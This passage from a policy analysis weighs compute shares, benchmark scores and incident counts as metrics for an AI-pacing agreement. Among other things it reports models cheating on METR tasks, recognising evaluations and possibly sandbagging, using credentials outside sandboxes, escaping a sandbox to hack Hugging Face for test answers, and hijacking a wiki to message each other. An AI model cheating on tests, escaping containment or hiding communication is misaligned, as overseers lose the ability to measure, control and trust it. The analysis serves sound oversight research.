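The total also needs a definition. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models run partly on chips rented from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether that capacity should count as the developer's. If our company also counted 250,000 H100-equivalents at a cloud partner, its total would rise from 1 million to 1.25 million, and it could use 250,000 for capability research instead of 200,000 and still report 20 per cent.

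### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing power from its chips or its electricity use. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A company that left a large data centre out of its logs would therefore risk being caught.

The proposed split between safety and capability research is much harder to check. A UN (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI lists the division of computing power between training and inference among the things that inspectors can verify now or soon, but that division does not separate safety research from capability research. Safety researchers train models too, and capability researchers run existing models to generate data and write code. Even with a sensor that detected training perfectly, an auditor could not tell what the training was for.

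The logs would help but would be incomplete, because some customers have agreements that stop the AI company from keeping their conversations. For these customers, the auditor could see which account used the model and how much text it processed, but not what the work was.

Even a correct split would not show exactly how much research a company does. According to Epoch AI, research tends to use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because experiments involve waiting, failed jobs and debugging. If a company ran its research chips at 40 per cent of peak speed instead of 30, it would do a third more computation in the same chip-hours, but its reported share would stay the same.

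### What counts as capability research

Suppose a team trains a model to stop cheating on programming tasks. The model becomes more honest, but it may also write better software. If it does, the training counts as capability research under Dean and Larsen's definition, which includes any work with some positive effect on capabilities. This definition makes it harder to pass off capability work as safety work, but it also gives a company near its cap a reason to drop safety research that makes its models more useful.

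Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is hard and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as companies cannot use the other category for work that greatly improves capabilities. But someone still has to judge how much a project will improve capabilities, and even its researchers may not know until it is finished.

Small differences in that judgement can noticeably change the result. In the example, 11 per cent of compute goes to other research after the cut. An auditor who counted a third of that research as capability research would put the company's share for capability research at almost 24 per cent, even without finding any false entries in the logs.

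Random sampling only partly solves this. If a tenth of the computing power labelled as other research belongs to misclassified projects, a sample of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. But the checker would have to recognise it from the company's own description. The company would classify its own activities, gain from a favourable result and know more about those activities than the checker, as banks do when they calculate risk weights with their own models.

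Experts have not agreed on what counts as capability research, or on how much risk a given share of computing power used for it creates. The proposal therefore rests on less scientific consensus than the Montreal Protocol did in 1987, when governments at least agreed on how to count CFCs.

### An error of about 6 per cent

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real slowdown would give companies strong reasons to evade it. The weaknesses that worry them most include misclassified research and computing power outside the company's own systems, and they warn that both can distort the figures without anyone explicitly lying. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could deceive the executives.

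Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under significant pressure. No company had built such a system when they wrote, so the figure is a forecast. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

If the cap is 20 per cent and the error is 6 per cent of all computing power, a company that reports 20 per cent could be using 26 per cent, which exceeds the cap by 30 per cent. With a cap of 15 per cent, the same error would let a company exceed the cap by 40 per cent. If the error is instead 6 per cent of the reported figure, a company that reports 20 per cent would be using at most 21.2 per cent, an excess that hardly matters.

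The larger error would not defeat the purpose of the cap, since a cut from 66 to 26 per cent is still large. But 6 per cent of a company's 1.7 million H100-equivalents is about 102,000, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four weeks at 40 per cent utilisation. A rival government might find that hard to accept. To be confident that the true share was no higher than 20 per cent, the parties would have to cap the reported share at 14 per cent, which would penalise companies that report accurately.

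A voluntary trial would probably not settle how large the error is, because companies might report their compute accurately when nothing depends on the reports. The German banks, similarly, understated risk only where it affected their capital requirements. A trial would still help to find honest mistakes and build the logs.

### Critics, rival plans and the companies

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks policymakers will try to pace AI at some point. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he accepts that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree on, but considers them "fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before continuing and limits on how much progress they may make at a time.

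Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather stop companies from using dangerous models internally than move compute around. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean reply that caps are about as good as such restrictions or slightly better, and that doing both would be best if politically feasible. A cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of restricting models come later and last longer.

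Amodei also favours blocking models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares a similar plan to braking only when the car is near a cliff. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the decisions would rest on judgements that people could dispute. That is true, but the compute cap also depends on a disputable judgement about what each project is for.

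The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, would wait longer before acting. It proposes first specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, then encouraging companies to move resources away from them only once they cross a threshold. This would spare harmless research, but auditors would need to classify computing jobs even more finely.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan questions whether compute for safety research should come from capability research. Gan simulates a company that can free compute for extra safety research by cutting either customer services or capability research. In the baseline case, taking the compute from customers early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial risk is lower. The best rule tested that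 also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. The result depends on how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured. If the result holds, a minimum share for safety research might work better than a cap on capability research, but a company could then meet its target by labelling more of its work as safety research.

It also matters who checks the companies' reports. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Using outside auditors only partly solves this problem, since two auditing firms confirmed contradictory accounts of the same Russian factories under Joint Implementation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out principles for much stronger audits of AI companies, but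 presents them as a deliberately ambitious long-term vision.

Companies have shown some interest in changing how they use their computing power, but less in letting outsiders verify it. According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift more of its computing power from R&D to inference. Leicht notes that cynics might see this as convenient, because Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs. Anthropic has let outside evaluators into the company and adopted its 14-day wait, but neither step makes public how it divides its computing power.

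No AI company appears to have published an audited breakdown of this kind as of early December 2026. Epoch AI's figures for the three companies are the nearest substitute, but they measure spending, not chip-hours, and do not separate capability research from safety research.

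## Scores on AI evaluations

An evaluation score describes what a model did in a test, which is closer to the harm an agreement is meant to prevent than counts of the chips and computing time that go into the model. Better algorithms, distillation and longer reasoning can make a model more dangerous without adding much to its training compute, but they should show up in its scores. An agreement that used a score as its metric would regulate the model's capability, or its tendency to misbehave, to prevent outcomes such as a cyberattack that the model makes possible.

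Some companies already tie their obligations to a model's capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, so it applies stronger safeguards to them. OpenAI judged that none of the three had reached the same level in improving AI itself.

### How a test produces a score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses "benchmark" to mean a set of test data combined with a way of measuring performance on it. The person running the test still writes the prompt and decides whether the model can search the web or run code, how long it can reason, how many attempts it gets, and what counts as a correct answer.

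The number of attempts alone can change a score completely. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Both figures are correct, and which one is relevant depends on how the model is used. A hacker can try ten times and keep whatever works, but a surgeon who asks for advice needs the first answer to be right.

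How evaluators grade cheating can affect a score even more. In June, METR (2026), a research group that tests advanced AI, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is expected to complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, which is its normal rule. It was 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes.

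METR used the same model and the same runs for all three estimates. If a treaty had capped the time horizon at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have complied under the normal rule, which counts cheating as failure and gives 11.3 hours, but not under the other two. The normal rule makes sense for a customer who wants the work done properly, but it could understate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might also have managed an honest solution. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

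### Tests that models outgrow

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Strong models all score near the maximum on a saturated test, so it can no longer be used to tell them apart.

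Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many disciplines, is following the same path. The best score on the full set was 8 per cent when Phan and colleagues published the exam in January 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 with tools, which account for part of the gain.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Tier 4 saturated in 14 months, and negotiators could easily spend that long agreeing on a threshold. Once a model answers every question correctly, its score can't rise any further, even though the model can keep improving. Uranium enrichment also has a maximum of 100 per cent, but that is a physical limit, because no uranium-238 is left to remove.

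Before a test saturates, its precision depends largely on its length. A model that answers half the questions correctly has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on a test of 50 questions and 1.6 points on a test of 1,000. Hard questions are expensive to write, so the most difficult tests tend to be short. Answer keys can also contain errors. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions.

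### METR's time horizon

A time horizon has no maximum, so in principle it can outlast any single test. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, and records whether it succeeds. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours is

1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β],

where h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model should then succeed on 82 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 12-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks. If a user needs it to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the limit is only about 70 minutes. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks. It does not show how long the model can work without supervision.

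The human times are approximate. METR times paid participants on the tasks, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that they probably take longer than professionals who already know the project. METR (2026) found in March that about 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR has no successful human attempt, it estimates the length, and about the same share of these estimates fall within a factor of four.

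Few of the tasks are long. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people drew sweeping conclusions about AI progress from only 14 samples. The post gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours. METR still put its horizon at 59 minutes because the model's failure on every task between two and four hours pulled the whole curve down. METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, raising the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By February, METR (2026) described the larger collection, which has no task longer than 30 hours, as nearly saturated too.

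The error is therefore largest for the strongest models, the ones an agreement would cover. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In a March analysis, METR attributes most of the uncertainty to the choice of tasks, which can often change a result by a factor of two in either direction. Using other reasonable curves lowers the horizon by up to 35 per cent for recent models. Correcting for noise in the human times might lower it by another 30 per cent, though anything from 0 to 60 per cent is possible. METR had also just fixed a mistake that had raised some recent results by up to 20 per cent.

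Fixing a model's failures on short tasks can also lower its 50 per cent horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that should take a person a few minutes. When METR replaced its results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Without the short-task failures, the curve could be steeper, so it dropped below 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Under a cap on the 50 per cent horizon, a developer could therefore lower its number by making its model more reliable.

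### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI takes another approach and combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks in its index at 41. The method comes from school examinations, where statisticians compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

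1 ÷ [1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))].

Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 145 should score just under 50 per cent on both, while one with a capability of 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. A computer can estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from thousands of such scores. As the old tests become too easy, Epoch AI can add harder ones and use the scores of models that took both to put them on the same scale.

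Epoch AI publishes a 90 per cent interval for each model and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that it may revisit these anchors. New data can also change a model's value even when the model's own results stay the same. An unaltered model could therefore comply with a limit in March and exceed it in June.

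A larger difficulty is that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) openly assumes one number can capture a model's capabilities. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may score low overall but be very capable in its own field. A model built only for hacking might fall below a general cap, so an agreement would need separate scores for the most worrying abilities. Epoch AI already publishes one for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind it, although Epoch AI controls the index.

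### Limits on capability and its growth

Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when developers create AI systems "above a specified capability level", which requires someone to specify that level. The SAFE AI Act, a bill that two Democrats and a Republican have drafted in the US House of Representatives, goes further and covers the speed of progress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a provision that would let the government's AI testing centre make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The centre could instead limit inputs, such as computing power. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than Tier 4 lasted.

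A limit on growth needs a scale on which equal steps mean the same thing, and raw test scores do not provide one. A gain of five points on Epoch AI's index raises a model's expected ARC-AGI score from 48 to 72 per cent if the model starts at 145, but only from about 88 to 96 per cent if it starts ten points higher. A rule that limited growth in the ARC-AGI score to ten percentage points a year would forbid the first improvement and allow the second. Epoch AI's index is designed to have equal steps, but their equality depends on its statistical model, and nobody has shown that each step adds the same amount of danger.

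*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, depends heavily on that idea. It suggests that companies should devote a quarter of their computing power to safety once their models reach 205 on the index. ptd derives this threshold by comparing a 2026 attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in which hackers caused 3 to 6 billion dollars of damage, with the Chernobyl disaster, which cost about 700 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the attack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, and ptd assumes that they also double the danger. Getting from the Binance figure to the Chernobyl one takes about seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points, which gives a threshold of around 205.

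ptd calls this heavily simplified and inaccurate, and wants above all to set a precedent for concrete commitments. But the example illustrates how little connects a capability number to a quantity of harm. Scientists could estimate how much ozone a tonne of CFC-11 destroys. There is no similar estimate for a point on a capability index.

Score thresholds may be more useful as a warning. METR has written a template for companies whose models are well behind the leaders. The company checks that its models score below certain levels on general and hazard-related benchmarks, and stronger safety measures apply if any model reaches one. The template calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities" and therefore sets the levels low. The check works as a first filter, like a compute threshold.

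Experts agree much less on which score would show that a model is dangerous than on whether a model solved a mathematics problem. They also disagree about where to set a limit. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes growing interest in "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to act if its models reach a certain capability, but argues that capability evaluations are not on track to show when models have reached it.

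### How developers raise their scores

High scores attract customers and investors, so most known gaming by developers pushes scores upwards. The simplest method is to train a model on the test questions, which can also happen by accident when copies circulate online. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI tested for this by writing new problems to match a popular set of primary-school arithmetic questions. Some models were up to 8 per cent less accurate on the new problems, but the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones.

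A model can also score better on public questions than on secret ones for innocent reasons. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50 per cent horizon by no more than a tenth, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40 per cent, from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR traced the difference almost entirely to a few tasks about optimising AI code. Opus 4.6 also does well at this kind of work elsewhere, and METR considers the scores legitimate. A treaty body that saw the same drop in a rival's model might be less willing to believe the explanation.

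Developers can also train a model for the style of a test without seeing the questions. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it ranked second. The version that Meta released for the public to download ranked far lower. The site's operator, LMArena, said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

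A third method is to submit many versions and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few large companies test models privately and choose which score to keep. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, enough to raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50 to 64 per cent. The researchers then submitted their own variants to the real site and found that several tries could raise the best score even when the models were nearly identical.

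LMArena replied that in 2024 it had publicly announced its policy on testing unreleased models, that every developer could submit more models, and that a rival's choice to test more models did not mean a company had been treated unfairly. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

The share of the advantage that comes from luck depends on how much the variants differ. The best of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With 3,000 votes per model, chance moves a rating by roughly 6 points, so a developer testing ten identical models would gain about 10 points by keeping the best score. A gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, which must come mostly from real differences between the variants. Choosing the best of several different models is ordinary product development, but leaderboard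 readers see only the best result, and a smaller company with one submission has no such choice.

Under a treaty cap, developers would want low scores, and leaderboards provide little evidence of how often they would try to get them. A developer could easily lower a score by allowing one attempt instead of ten, withholding tools or cutting the time for reasoning, then report the result accurately. The cost of disguise, C, in the cheating inequality would therefore be close to zero. An agreement would have to fix all these settings, or let inspectors look for the settings that produce the model's best performance.

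### Models that recognise the test

The quantities behind the older metrics, such as the enrichment of uranium, did not change because an inspector was present. People do react to inspection. Munich's habitual fare dodgers, for example, learned to recognise ticket inspectors. An AI model can sometimes infer from the wording of a task or an implausible file system that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

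The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in December (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it behaves rather than what it can do. The figure does not show that the model was sure of this or that it acted differently as a result.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But it said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its real-world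 behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. The improvement may well be real, since better training could produce it, but the test alone cannot rule out that the model's suspicion contributed.

The possible error depends on how well a model can tell tests from real work. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of tasks when it believes the task is real, and never when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in a share a of actual tests and a share b of real tasks. Then

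measured rate = r × (1 − a), and real rate = r × (1 − b).

With r = 5 per cent, a = 0.96 and b = 0.1, testers would measure misbehaviour in 0.2 per cent of tasks, while the rate in real use would be 4.5 per cent. If the model were equally suspicious of real work, with b = 0.96, the measurement would be accurate. Apart from a, these values are invented, and the assumption of perfect behaviour under suspicion is extreme. The calculation still shows that testers need to know b as well as a, and they can learn b only from real use.

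Evaluation awareness also affects capability tests, because a model could deliberately underperform. Testing the same model more often does not help with either problem, because if the model recognises every test, all the results are wrong in the same direction, as the American estimates of Soviet nuclear yields were.

### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

The closest precedent is Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where it drove a standard cycle on rollers. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect those conditions. According to the EPA's notice of violation of September 2015, the software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road,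 where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs.

The laboratory instruments were accurate, and more laboratory tests would have given the same result. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to drive the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The team reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW generally stayed near or below the limit on the same roads, so the test conditions could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

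Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to change their software. California's regulators tested the repaired cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its next models. It said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software used in the deception.

Road tests are harder to game than laboratory tests but less precise, because traffic, hills and weather affect the result. For this reason, when the European Union introduced them in 2017, it at first let new models emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

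The analogy is weaker on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the test, and researchers later found it in the cars' engine computers. A language model can become good at recognising tests because it understands text well, without any instruction from its developer. An inspector would have no line of code to point to, and would struggle to decide whether the developer had broken a rule.

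### Secret tests, outside testers and monitoring

Keeping a test's questions secret protects it from leaks only if the developer cannot read them while its model answers, which is hard to guarantee when the model runs on the developer's own computers. Secrecy also does not stop a model from noticing that an unfamiliar task looks artificial. Tests built from real work would look more natural, but METR (2026) notes that its own tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that take months involve other people.

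Outside testers can at least choose the settings and publish results the developer would rather leave out. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other campaign groups asked the US Senate to make independent audits of AI models mandatory. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, with power to test models even before internal use, while two rival bills would rely on independent organisations. An auditor has a reason to please a company that chooses and pays it. A government evaluator does not, but under a treaty, another country's government might be less willing to accept one.

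Monitoring a model in use is the counterpart of the road test. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, treats monitoring as one part of oversight, alongside audits before release and investigations afterwards. Monitoring shows how the model behaves in real work, and comparing that with its test results would reveal the kind of gap that exposed Volkswagen. However, real conversations have no answer key, and some customers do not let the developer keep theirs. Monitoring also begins only once the model is in use, which may be too late for a model that could help build a weapon.

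Tests before release can still stop a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI evidently took the results seriously, since it delayed a product in a competitive market. The model's failure is also evidence that evaluation awareness has not made alignment tests useless, though a pass is harder to interpret. OpenAI set the standard and made the decision itself. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

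## Counts of AI incidents

An incident count is the number of harmful or nearly harmful AI events recorded over a period. It is closer to the outcome than an evaluation score because it covers what AI systems have done rather than what they might do. An agreement could in principle cap the number of serious incidents that each country's AI companies cause in a year.

### One break-in, four totals

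The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed common definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so a near miss would count as a hazard.

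The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a borderline case. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

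The break-in does not count as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report under California's SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer was not testing for that behaviour. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought it unclear whether the break-in met these conditions, especially the one about catastrophe. In August a state official told a hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

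The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident counts as one incident in the European Union because OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the German think tank cep, argues that the AI Act excludes testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

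The break-in is also a single incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection compiled mostly from news reports. Its entry, *Incident 1604*, groups 12 articles and company statements.

The OECD's monitor, which uses software to find and classify news stories, has at least nine entries on the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The first, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classes the event as disruption of critical infrastructure, while some later entries class it as harm to property. News of an Alabama state investigation prompted another entry in August, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). Some of the nine also cover break-ins by other companies' models, so they are not all pure duplicates.

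If Hugging Face had blocked the agents at the last moment, the totals would have changed again. The OECD monitor would still have included the event, because its headline figure counts both incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database, which covers "harms or near harms", could also have listed it. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, so OpenAI would have had less reason to file a report.

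### Lists compiled from the news

Editors of the AI Incident Database added 101 incident IDs from August to October 2025, 108 from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April 2026, and 148 from May to July 2026. The IDs have since passed 1,780.

The increase does not show that AI became more harmful. The editor, Daniel Atherton, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that clusters partly reflect what the editors researched. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed AI-generated videos about its election and then searched back through the local press. Other new entries describe much older events, such as a wrongful arrest in 2021.

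The OECD monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between an event and a database. Someone has to recognise that AI caused the harm, someone has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If 60 per cent of events pass each filter, 13 per cent enter the database. If 70 per cent pass each filter, 24 per cent enter it, so the count nearly doubles even though the number of incidents hasn't changed.

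A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user is likely to pass the filters, but harms that develop slowly are not. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone can report. The databases also rely mainly on English-language sources.

### Reports required by law

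Mandatory reports should capture events that journalists never hear about. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, failing to report can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, says many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined.

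SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a statement of whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident.

The first official reports are not public, so outsiders mostly know only that some exist, and even that can be uncertain. For example, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send one another messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites a European Commission spokesman who confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI did not report the incident.

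Euractiv also reports that OpenAI had filed nothing about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed in September that the company's agents had targeted it in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacking.

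California keeps its incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A count of zero could mean that no qualifying incidents occurred or that nobody reported the ones that did. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

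### Why a count is not a rate

Suppose a country's AI systems perform 1 billion tasks in one year and its database records 100 incidents. The next year they perform 3 billion tasks and the database records 200. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 100 to about 67 per billion tasks. A cap on the count would penalise the country for using more AI even though the average task had become safer, while a cap on the rate would allow twice as many harmful incidents.

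Both conclusions assume that the database records the same share of incidents each year. If it recorded 40 per cent in the first year and 20 per cent in the second, the true number of incidents rose from 250 to 1,000. The true rate then rose from 250 to 333 per billion tasks, although the published rate fell by a third.

The share of incidents that get reported may fall, because journalists lose interest in events that have become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that an index of incidents has declined relative to AI use. It also suggests that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater public attention, in which case some of the decline may not be real.

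Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. OpenAI's high count may reflect ChatGPT's popularity or press interest in the company as much as the safety of its products.

Airlines can divide accidents by flights, but AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A chatbot's answer to one question and an agent's two days of programming could each count as one task. Developers also hold most of the data on use, so they would supply both the denominator and many of the incident reports.

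### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Researchers can do the same with two incident lists:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ events on both lists.

Suppose one database lists 200 events and another lists 150, with 30 events in both. The second database then includes 15 per cent of the first one's events. If it also includes 15 per cent of all events, its 150 imply a total of 1,000. The two databases together list 320 different events, so about 680 would be missing from both. Chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 700 to 1,250.

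The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an event more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails when both databases rely on the press. Suppose 3,000 events occurred, newspapers covered 1,000 of them, and each database picked its events at random from those 1,000. The lists would still have about 30 events in common, and the estimate would still be 1,000, which is right for the events newspapers covered but misses the other 2,000.

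Editors do not pick stories at random either. If dramatic events are more likely to enter both databases, and 75 events appear in both, the estimate drops to 400. But if researchers fail to match 10 of the 30 shared events, the estimate rises to 1,500. Matching is hard when one database has nine entries for a single break-in.

A third list can help researchers estimate how much the lists depend on one another, but not if all three come from the news. Data that journalists do not influence, such as insurance claims or hospital records, would be a better second source.

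### What happened to injury logs

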